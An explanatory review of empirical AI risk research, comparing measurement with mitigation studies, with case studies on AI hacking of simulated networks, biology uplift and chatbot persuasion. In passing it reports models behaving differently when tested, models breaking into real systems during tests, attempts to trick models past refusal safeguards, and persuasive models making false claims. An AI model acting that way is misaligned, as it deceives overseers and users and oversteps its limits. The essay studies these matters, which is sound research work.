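# Which AI risks have been studied empirically, and how research funding should change

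## What counts as measuring an AI risk, and what counts as reducing it?

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code. The term also covers agents, which build on the same models and carry out tasks with little supervision. Risk measurement means collecting data on whether these systems cause a harm, how often, how badly and why. Mitigation research means designing or improving ways to prevent or reduce harm. Researchers in universities, companies and government institutes do both kinds of work, and public programmes pay for both. Judging whether the programmes fund the two in sensible proportions requires telling them apart, but much AI safety work is hard to classify.

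### Risk and its parts

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the last day to register, the chatbot gives the date from the previous election, and the voter misses the deadline. The harm is the lost vote, and the risk is the chance of that harm combined with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines risk in roughly the same way.

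Exposure is how many people or systems encounter an AI system, how often, and in what setting. In this example, it includes how many voters ask a chatbot the question and whether they ask months ahead or on the last evening. Vulnerability is how likely an exposed person or institution is to be harmed when something goes wrong. A first-time voter who has never heard of the election office may miss the chance to vote because of the error, while someone who checks the date on the office's website would be unaffected. A driver of risk is anything that makes the harm more likely or more severe. For example, the model's training data may end before the state moved its deadline, or the developer may have cut testing short because a competitor was about to release a model. High exposure and high vulnerability are also drivers, but they have separate names because researchers cannot learn about either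 by examining the model.

If a million voters in a hypothetical election ask a chatbot for a voting deadline, 5% get a wrong date, and one in fifty of those acts on it and misses the deadline, then 1,000 people lose their vote. Testing the chatbot measures only the 5% error rate. With the same error rate, ten people would lose their vote if only 10,000 asked, and none would if everyone checked the date.

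The vocabulary varies between authors. Bengio and colleagues call drivers "risk factors", and in their glossary they define a "vulnerability" as a flaw in a system that an attacker could exploit, which is the usual sense in computer security.

### Four kinds of work

Researchers can list an AI risk, measure it, design a mitigation, or test whether the mitigation works in use. Suppose a chatbot gives voters the wrong date for a voting deadline. Listing the risk means entering "false voting information" in a catalogue of AI risks. Measuring it means finding out how often chatbots get the date wrong, or how many voters miss the deadline as a result. One mitigation is to make the chatbot look up the date online before it answers. Testing that mitigation means checking whether fewer voters miss the deadline once it is running.

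A laboratory test of a mitigation doesn't show how well it works in use, though people easily mistake one for the other. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, described a laboratory test in a 2026 update on its election safeguards. Its staff wrote over 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each in three variations, and recorded whether Claude ran a web search in response. This tests whether the safeguard switches on, but not whether voters then come away with the right date. Mitigations can perform much worse in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which tools for detecting deepfakes (AI-generated media showing events that never happened) performed about 50% worse on real examples than on the standard test sets. In another study they cite, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%, so participants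 still missed most of them. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence that wider measures to help society withstand AI-related shocks, such as public education, are effective.

Testing in use also depends on measurement, unlike design. An engineer can build the web search without knowing how many voters chatbots mislead, but nobody can show that it reduced that number without knowing what it was before.

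### The AI Risk Repository

The most extensive list of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. Their searches returned 17,288 articles, and after screening and expert recommendations they kept 74 documents that each propose a classification of AI risks. They extracted 1,725 categories and sub-categories from these documents and sorted 1,506 of them into seven domains with 24 subdomains, including fraud, overreliance on AI and environmental harm. A separate scheme classifies entries by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether they do so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after release.

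The Repository is useful because it helps readers notice when the same word refers to different risks. One author may use "privacy" to mean that a model leaks its training data, while another means freedom from government surveillance. The Repository also shows which risks other frameworks omit. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and just 7% of frameworks mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another.

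But an entry shows only that someone who wrote a framework thought the risk belonged there, not that the harm occurs. The same risk can be entered many times, once for each document that mentions it, so the total grows as people publish more frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new documents and about 200 new categories, an increase that could happen without any risk having grown. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that deal with only one category of risk, so a framework without any data could be included but a careful count of a single harm could not. When classifying causes, they set aside 87 entries that did not fit their definition of risk; one read "Governance - Regulation" and did not explain what the danger was. They acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity.

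The list also mixes harms with drivers of harm. "Competitive dynamics" has its own subdomain, as environmental harm does, although a race between developers harms people only indirectly, by raising the chance that one of them releases something unsafe. This matters little in a catalogue but a great deal to anyone deciding what to measure. Researchers can in principle count lost votes, but to attribute them to competition they must also know what developers would have done without it.

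### Work that is hard to place

In red-teaming, people or automated tools play the part of an attacker to find a system's weaknesses. This produces findings, as measurement does, but developers often want them in order to repair the system, and the number of successful attacks does not give a rate for anything outside the exercise. As Bengio and colleagues note, the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they play, and a red team's failure to find a weakness does not show that the risk is low. A successful attack shows that there is a way past the safeguards, but not how many users will find it, which is a question about exposure.

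Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is even harder to classify. If researchers found the internal activity that accompanies a model's false statements, they might use it to detect those statements, which would be measurement, or to suppress them, which would be mitigation. Some interpretability work is basic science and does neither yet.

Model evaluation covers any systematic test of a model, and a capability evaluation tests what the model can do under set conditions. A capability evaluation measures one driver of risk, but not the harm itself. Companies and governments also rely partly on the scores when they make release decisions, which makes the test part of a safeguard. Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently in each, which complicates evaluation.

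The most workable rule seems to be to sort studies by their results rather than the names of their methods. A study that estimates a harm or one of its drivers is measurement, one that produces a tool or a training technique is mitigation research, and some studies are both. The rule doesn't settle whether a test of an AI system's ability counts as a measurement of risk when nobody has looked at exposure or vulnerability, and that choice can substantially change any tally of the field.

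### What each type of evidence can establish

Measurement itself rests on evidence of very unequal reach.

| Type of evidence | What it consists of | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Forecasts, surveys of specialists, reasoned argument | That a harm is plausible, and by what route it might arise |
| Capability evaluation | Tests of a model under set conditions | What the model can do in those conditions |
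| Incident record | Reports of harms and near misses, usually from the press or a company disclosure | That a kind of event has happened at least once |
| Deployment data | Logs and error reports from systems after release | How often people use a system in a given way |
| Controlled experiment with people | Random assignment of some people to an AI system and others to a comparison | Whether the system changed those people, in that setting |
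| Population outcome | Statistics for a whole society, such as votes, injuries or wages | Whether the total has moved, though seldom why |

Experts give reasons both to expect and to doubt that chatbots will change people's political opinions. Bengio and colleagues report that growing dependence on chatbots, and training on users' feedback, could make AI more persuasive. They also report that reaching people with a message often costs more than producing it, and that people who hear competing views may discount any one of them. Argument alone will not settle the question, and specialists can misjudge even their own systems. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that slipped arguments about a universal basic income into ordinary conversations. They expected nearly every participant to encounter the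 subject at least once, but after five weeks only a third had.

Testing how well a model persuades requires people to persuade, so this kind of capability evaluation is also an experiment on people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned online participants to models from four companies or to a placebo such as an unrelated video. On immigration, one of the two issues studied, another group watched a human advocate for 30 to 60 seconds. The design can rank the models and compare them with a person, but it doesn't measure whether people would have these conversations outside the study.

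Velez and colleagues describe an incident in May 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The incident shows that a widely used chatbot can start pushing a political claim that nobody asked about, but not how many users believed it. Incident records probably also overrepresent blatant cases, because reporters are much less likely to notice a chatbot that leans only slightly in its choice of arguments.

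Deployment data can supply the missing measure of exposure, but the results depend on timing and definitions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations in the sample, asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that more than 5% of conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September figure. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, put politics at half a percent of US conversations in April and May, but it counted only conversations mainly about politics, while Anthropic's 5.75% included any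 that touched on it.

These logs also belong to the companies. Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each analyse roughly 250,000 conversations, and believes that no outside researchers had previously published independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The logs record what people asked but don't show how the answers affected their opinions. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. These may well be the voters most easily swayed by an answer, but usage data can't confirm that.

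To learn whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind, researchers have to randomly assign people to use it or not, and the result still depends on the setting. Using random assignment within one study, Velez and colleagues found that a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions spread), while eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved them by 0.034. The larger figure is the effect once a persuasive conversation takes place, whereas the smaller one includes people who never had one, because participants mostly chose their own subjects and 40% never encountered the argument.

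None of these studies measured population outcomes, meaning actual votes or opinion across a country. The Free Systems analysis used roughly the right design, but it measured the effect of elections on chatbot use. It compared eight states that held primary elections in May with 22 that voted later, and found that a primary raised the political share of Claude conversations by about a fifth. Measuring the effect of chatbot use on elections would require comparing election results in places that differ in chatbot use and in little else. Velez and colleagues estimate that their covert chatbot would have shifted a hypothetical ballot by about one percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but it would be extremely hard to detect in the results.

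## How much research measures risks, and how much tries to reduce them?

Nobody appears to have sorted the whole literature on AI risk into measurement and mitigation, but several groups have counted parts of it for other purposes, and their categories allow a rough estimate. At machine-learning conferences, papers on mitigation seem to outnumber papers on measurement, though the ratio ranges from about nine to one to nearly even, depending on how one classifies a few large, ambiguous topics. In research on the people who use AI, by contrast, many studies demonstrate a risk but few test a remedy.

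### Eleven institutions, up to March 2025

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They found 9,439 by searching titles and abstracts from January 2020 to March 2025 for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". To find the work on safety and reliability, they kept papers containing at least one word from a list that included "bias", "risk" and "testing", then used an OpenAI model to screen them. The model rejected about two-thirds, leaving 1,178 papers, or 12% of the total.

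Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper according to the share of its authors at each institution. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, it counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This method gives 3,578 academic and 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI. About one in eight of the academic papers and one in six of the corporate papers concern safety or reliability.

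They then searched for eight topics they considered high-stakes once a system is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 217 academic papers and 67 corporate papers matched, which is 6% and 4% of each group's generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Companies produced eight papers on misinformation, and universities produced 53. On behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear), companies produced six and universities 16. None of the behavioural papers dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots. Counting citations instead of papers gives nearly the same percentages, so the paper counts aren't hiding a few very influential papers on these topics.

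These percentages show how often researchers mention a topic, not how often they study a risk. A paper counts as medical if its abstract mentions a hospital, whatever the paper is about. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety research, so most of them are probably about making models useful to doctors or banks. This inflates the count of risk research, but two other problems shrink it. The search would miss a study of lonely teenagers and their chatbots if the abstract used none of the listed words, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which companies describe a new model and often report its capability evaluations.

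The gap between research on AI systems in the laboratory and in actual use is clearer. Strauss and colleagues asked two language models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and estimated that only 15–35% dealt substantively with systems after release, for example through user studies or live monitoring. The estimate is loose because both models left many papers unclassified. Only four papers in the database addressed content moderation and filtering, two mitigations that chatbot companies rely on. So these eleven institutions neglect research on deployed systems, whether it measures harm or prevents it. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to companies not sharing their usage records, and propose giving outside researchers access.

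Their data stop in March 2025, and most of the safety papers at the large machine-learning conferences are newer than that.

### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

Three of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. In a 2026 analysis, a language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, and three-quarters of the safety papers date from those last two years.

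In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) applied almost the same four classes to 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the same three conferences, a fourth on AI in general, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. The study mainly examines how safety research treats harm to Black communities, but it also sorts its 2,182 safety papers into subdomains, so the two studies can be compared. They aren't fully independent, because their conferences overlap and both relied on DeepSeek models to classify papers.

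Neither classification labels papers as measurement or mitigation, so the last column below adds a label for each subdomain, based on what most of its papers probably produce. A reader could reasonably label several subdomains differently.

| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 | Neither |
| Alignment training (training a model to act as people intend) | 457 | 398 | Mitigation |
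| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs crafted to cause errors) | 298 | 127 | Unclear |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 | Measurement, on a broad reading |
| Safeguards (filters and similar protections) | 199 | 124 | Mitigation |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 113 | Mitigation |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 | Measurement |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 | Mitigation |
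| Safety of several AI systems together | 45 | 19 | Other |
| Scheming and deception (models hiding their aims) | 34 | 14 | Measurement |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 37 | Other |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 | Other |
| Control (containing a model that may work against its operators) | 9 | 2 | Mitigation |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 | Other |
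| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 5 | 3 | Measurement |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 | Measurement |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 | Other |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no category | 91 | Measurement |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no category | 13 | Measurement |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 | |

At the three conferences, the five mitigation subdomains add up to 882 papers, or 38% of the safety total. The measurement subdomains add up to 97, or 4%, so mitigation papers outnumber measurement papers by about nine to one. If red-teaming also counts as measurement, the measurement total rises to 383 papers (16%) and the ratio falls to 2.3 to one.

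Adding up Silva's figures in the same way gives 655 mitigation papers (30%) and 133 measurement papers (6%), a ratio of about five to one. If red-teaming counts as measurement, there are 555 measurement papers (25%) and the ratio falls to 1.2 to one.

The two classifications seem to separate red-teaming from adversarial robustness differently. Together, these categories make up 25% of safety papers in both classifications. But the two are nearly equal in size at the three conferences, whereas red-teaming accounts for more than three-quarters of the combined papers in Silva's figures. Some of the difference may come from the choice of conferences. The rest presumably comes from how a language model, reading only abstracts, distinguished attacks from defences.

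Interpretability is an even larger category, with 28% of the papers in one classification and 35% in the other. Counting it as measurement would put measurement ahead of mitigation, by 1,040 papers to 882 at the three conferences and by 1,316 to 655 in Silva's data. That seems too generous to measurement, because a study of how a model represents a concept usually doesn't estimate a harm or one of its drivers. Counting interpretability as mitigation would be about as hard to defend, and would put mitigation ahead by four to one even with red-teaming counted as measurement.

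Regrouping the subdomains also cannot separate the two kinds of work, because each subdomain is a topic and researchers can do either kind on the same topic. A paper under "scheming and deception" may report how often models deceive their users or offer a way to prevent this. A paper under "safeguards" may only show that a filter fails. Settling the ratio would require coding each paper by what it produced.

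### What the conference counts leave out

Some kinds of measurement rarely appear in conference papers. Silva excluded journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, as well as separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of dangerous capabilities would naturally go. Companies and government institutes often publish their capability evaluations as their own reports. Machine-learning conferences also publish little social science or medicine, so an experiment like the eight-week trial of covert political persuasion by Velez and colleagues would normally appear elsewhere. These omissions probably remove more measurement than mitigation, since engineers do submit new training methods to these conferences, but how much more is unknown.

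The safety total also leaves out studies of AI risks that fall under other classes. A study of how often chatbots give voters the wrong deadline would probably go under truthfulness and reliability, and one showing that a hiring tool rejects women would go under ethics.

Silva's data also include the kind of evidence each safety and ethics paper used, which gives some idea of how much this matters. This is the closest thing to a large-scale, direct coding of which papers measure something. A paper could count under more than one kind of evidence.

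| Evidence or method | Share of 4,226 ethics papers | Share of 2,182 safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audits of a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Systems in use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Scores computed automatically | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Attacks on a model | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Analysis of a model's inner workings | 2.2% | 37.6% |

Ethics papers were about nine times as likely as safety papers to use data from participants and six times as likely to draw on deployed systems, so a narrow definition of safety leaves out a good deal of measurement. But even with the two groups pooled, only about 7% of papers used data from participants and about 3% drew on deployed systems.

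Silva also found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of that gap comes from the definition used, because a mention of catastrophic risk alone didn't count as social harm. A paper on keeping models from helping to make a biological weapon could therefore be counted as not mentioning harm to people.

The evidence figures also have weaknesses. The model read only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a small user study reported only in the body of a paper. Silva's main checks compared the model's labels with a second model's, but they covered the screening of papers and the labels for harm and race, not the labels for evidence. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a central aim of a paper, and much of that agreement could have arisen by chance.

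*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a 2024 review of more than 200 safety evaluations, supports the same conclusion. Most of the evaluations tested only the model, not the people or setting around it. Few covered anything other than text, and several ethical and social risks had no evaluations. All the evaluations count as measurement, but most reveal little about exposure or vulnerability.

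The choice of definition also changes the apparent size of the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a language-model filter, to collect 6,442 papers. They labelled 45% as purely safety, 46% as purely ethics and the rest as mixed. In Silva's data, safety makes up only a third of the two fields combined. Silva compared the two studies and found that their ethics labels agreed closely, but that Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly, including robustness and explainability.

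The largest estimate comes from the Research Almanac, a database run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly twenty times as many as in either conference classification, but only about 2% of all AI research. ETO chose a very broad definition and trained a model to find matching articles. ETO warns that the model makes mistakes, and the data omit articles published only in Chinese.

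The estimates can also change between editions. ETO first reported that 30% of safety articles had an author at an American organisation, but its later tables, for 2019–2024, put the share at 21%, with China at 12%. Some articles lack information about their authors' countries, so these shares are uncertain. The Almanac doesn't separate measurement from mitigation, but it does show that the conference papers may be only a small part of the wider literature.

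*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) includes some of the work that conference counts miss. It compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them gathered from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The collection runs to July 2025. Because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose two groups of almost equal size, the totals don't show which field is larger.

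One of the two authors read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories from lists of risks and mitigations. The safety lists had 56 risks and 70 mitigations, and the ethics lists had 60 and 79. These are counts of categories, so they don't measure the amount of research, and a paper can address a risk without collecting any data on it. The coding is more useful for showing what each field works on. Ethics papers mostly examine harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions that people can't appeal, while safety papers mostly try to anticipate harms from models' future capabilities.

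AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and 95.4% of papers fell into the group they call "disengagement". Three-quarters of ethics papers never mentioned AI safety, and 60% of safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. The scores involve a lot of judgement. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model at first, and substantially after reading its reasons and revising some of their own scores. But so many papers were classed as disengaged that a fair number of errors wouldn't change the overall result. If the result is right, researchers who design safety measures may seldom see the measurements that ethics researchers have already made.

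All these counts treat papers as equal. An eight-week trial with paid participants counts the same as a benchmark that a student can run in an afternoon. Most of a field's money could therefore go to measurement even if most of its papers are about mitigation, and none of the counts shows how public grants are divided. Papers also vary in quality. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) checks 72 papers on the security and safety of language models, and on their use in security work, for nine mistakes that can undermine such research. Neither conference classification includes such a check, so a badly designed study adds as much to the totals as a good one.

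### Reviews that record both the risk and the response

A few smaller reviews come closer to coding measurement and mitigation directly. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in systems that let a language model search a collection of documents, labels the main purpose of each of its 72 papers as attack, mitigation or neither, and records whether the researchers ran experiments. Direct coding is therefore practical, at least on a narrow topic. But the scheme has no separate label for measurement, so a study of how often such systems leak private data in ordinary use would have to go under "neither".

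*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, covers mainly peer-reviewed safety research and treats the risks that papers address and the mitigations they propose as separate questions. This again doesn't show whether researchers measured a risk or only used it as the reason for building something.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did ask that question in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, which is about what goes wrong when an AI assistant made for one person starts to involve other people. For instance, family members who share an account may see one another's conversations, or an assistant may read emails from people who never agreed to it. The researchers selected 58 studies from 3,470 search results and some additional searching, and identified 118 distinct risks in them.

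For 94 of the 118 risks (80%), the study that described the risk presented its own evidence from interviews, experiments or tests of a system. The other 24 were supported only by argument. The researchers built or tested a response to only 32 of the risks (27%). For another 70 (59%) they only suggested future work, and for the remaining 16 (14%) they suggested nothing.

Measurement appears well ahead of mitigation here, the opposite of the conference result, but much of the difference comes from how Chen and colleagues chose their studies. A study had to connect the assistant's involvement of another person to an identifiable risk, and they rejected 65 papers at the last stage because they could not find that connection. Their rule explicitly excluded papers that only introduced a technique for adapting assistants to several users. A paper that presented a privacy filter without first showing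 a leak would have been left out, so we can't tell from the review how common mitigation research is.

The review also uses "empirical" broadly. In one study, two people ran the same application in separate sessions on a shared server, and both sessions used a data store that didn't distinguish between them. This shows that one user's information could reach another, but not how many applications have the flaw or how often anyone has seen a stranger's data because of it. Many of the 94 risks may have evidence of this sort.

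The figures are more informative about mitigation within the qualifying studies, where most researchers who found a problem only recommended a solution. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) found much the same in research on people under 18. The review covered 100 empirical studies and recorded whether each protective measure had only been proposed, had been designed or built, or had been evaluated. For most risks, the literature offered only proposals. Few measures had been designed, and fewer had been evaluated.

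The selection of papers matters here too. Saha and colleagues accepted only empirical studies, and 71 of the 100 came from CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers. Their search also returned 394 records from a leading computer-security conference, but only one qualified. One author did the first round of screening and most of the coding.

The reviews suggest that the balance between measuring and reducing risks depends on who does the research. People who study users can interview them and observe problems, but often can't change the product. Machine-learning researchers can retrain a model or add a filter, and have less reason to recruit many participants. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both sets of figures better than the idea that the whole field prefers one kind of work.

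Neither group often tests whether a mitigation protects anyone. The evaluations that Saha and colleagues did find often measured technical performance, such as the accuracy of one component, rather than whether young people came to less harm.

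## Which dangerous abilities and uses of AI have been measured?

Researchers have produced some careful studies of four risks: cyberattack, biological misuse, political persuasion, and models that act against their instructions. For any of these to cause harm, a model or a person using one must be able to do the dangerous thing and attempt it, the attempt must succeed outside a test, and it must hurt somebody. Researchers know far more about ability than about the later steps. The main exception came by accident, when models being tested on simulated computer systems broke into real ones.

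### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for the hardest one.

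Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find.

AISI compared three OpenAI models with one another but not with human attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 11 attempts that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’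 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is for the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI also observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they in effect started with a foothold in the network.

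Other conditions made the attack harder. The models had no internet access and no employees to deceive, and a small network offers fewer ways in. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve them.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 78% would produce such a run about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably higher. But every attempt was on the same network, so the sample contains only one network. A hundred more runs would measure the success rate on Zero Energy more precisely but show almost nothing about the rate on a second company's network.

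A second evaluator reached a more limited conclusion about the older Astra model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's scores for separate skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52% on evading detection, against 51% for Sol. Zero Energy had nobody watching, so it barely tested evading detection, the skill that had improved least.

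The results therefore don't show whether either model could stay hidden on a live network, keep its access or do lasting damage. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, or how often an attacker could get past the safeguards on the public versions. OpenAI has partly tested those safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages can't be converted into the chance that an attack succeeds, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, but a long attack needs many answers in a row, and repeated attempts may lead the company to restrict the account.

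### Helping beginners in the laboratory

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they give beginners harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. Beginners can already find a great deal online, so researchers need a comparison group that uses ordinary internet search to measure how much a chatbot adds.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks in a real laboratory. About 5.2% of the language model group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The difference amounts to roughly one person and could easily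 be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The group with language models did better than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. In the task with the widest gap, 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the success rate, to 2.62. Participants with the models also probably got further through the intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence that models of that period did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within weeks, but it is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

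The effect was much larger on written work. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had experts' scores for four sets of problems, and beginners with models outscored the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners weren't getting the most out of the models.

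The two studies used different participants and tasks, so comparing their results doesn't cleanly measure the gap between knowing and doing. But that gap could plausibly explain the contrast, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing that something has gone wrong, and a chatbot can't detect a mistake that the user doesn't report. If so, a model's score on written biology questions probably overstates how much it helps a beginner in the lab.

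Neither study covers trained scientists, organised groups or people who have years to practise. The laboratory trial also used models that were more than a year old by December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the newest ones. Specialised AI tools for biology may also raise the risk. In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether coding agents could recreate such tools from limited published information, which could weaken some developers' efforts to control who can use the originals. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people with harmful intentions consult a chatbot about biology, or how often it helps them, and the companies may not know either.

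### Changing political opinions

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can try to change people's real opinions and measure whether it worked. A United Nations scientific panel on AI has cited shifts of up to 25 percentage points. The figure appears to come from three experiments that researchers at AISI and several universities published in *Science* in December 2025.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes how 19 language models argued with people in the UK about 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned 76,977 participants to either a conversation with a model that tried to persuade them or a control group, then asked how far they agreed with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

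The "percentage points" are points on that scale. A shift of 25 means that the average person moved by 25 points, perhaps from 30 to 55, not that a quarter of people changed sides. That shift also came from a deliberate effort to find the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, which moved people by about 16 points on average and by about 26 among those who initially disagreed with the statement. People who begin by disagreeing have more room to move towards agreement, so their figure would tend to be higher even if everyone found the arguments equally convincing.

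Hackenburg and colleagues also found that training a model specifically for persuasion increased its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The most persuasive versions tended to make more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false, about 30% in the most persuasive combination of methods. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

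Opinions about candidates in a real election seem harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, ran experiments before elections in three countries. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. American voters had probably already heard most of the arguments about both candidates, whereas few people in the British study are likely to have held firm views on all the issues they were given.

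These effects apply to people who agreed to the conversation, and the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested had a far smaller effect. The experiments didn't measure how anyone voted, how many campaigns use persuasive chatbots, how many voters would keep talking to one without being paid, or what happens when both sides use them.

### Models that act against instructions

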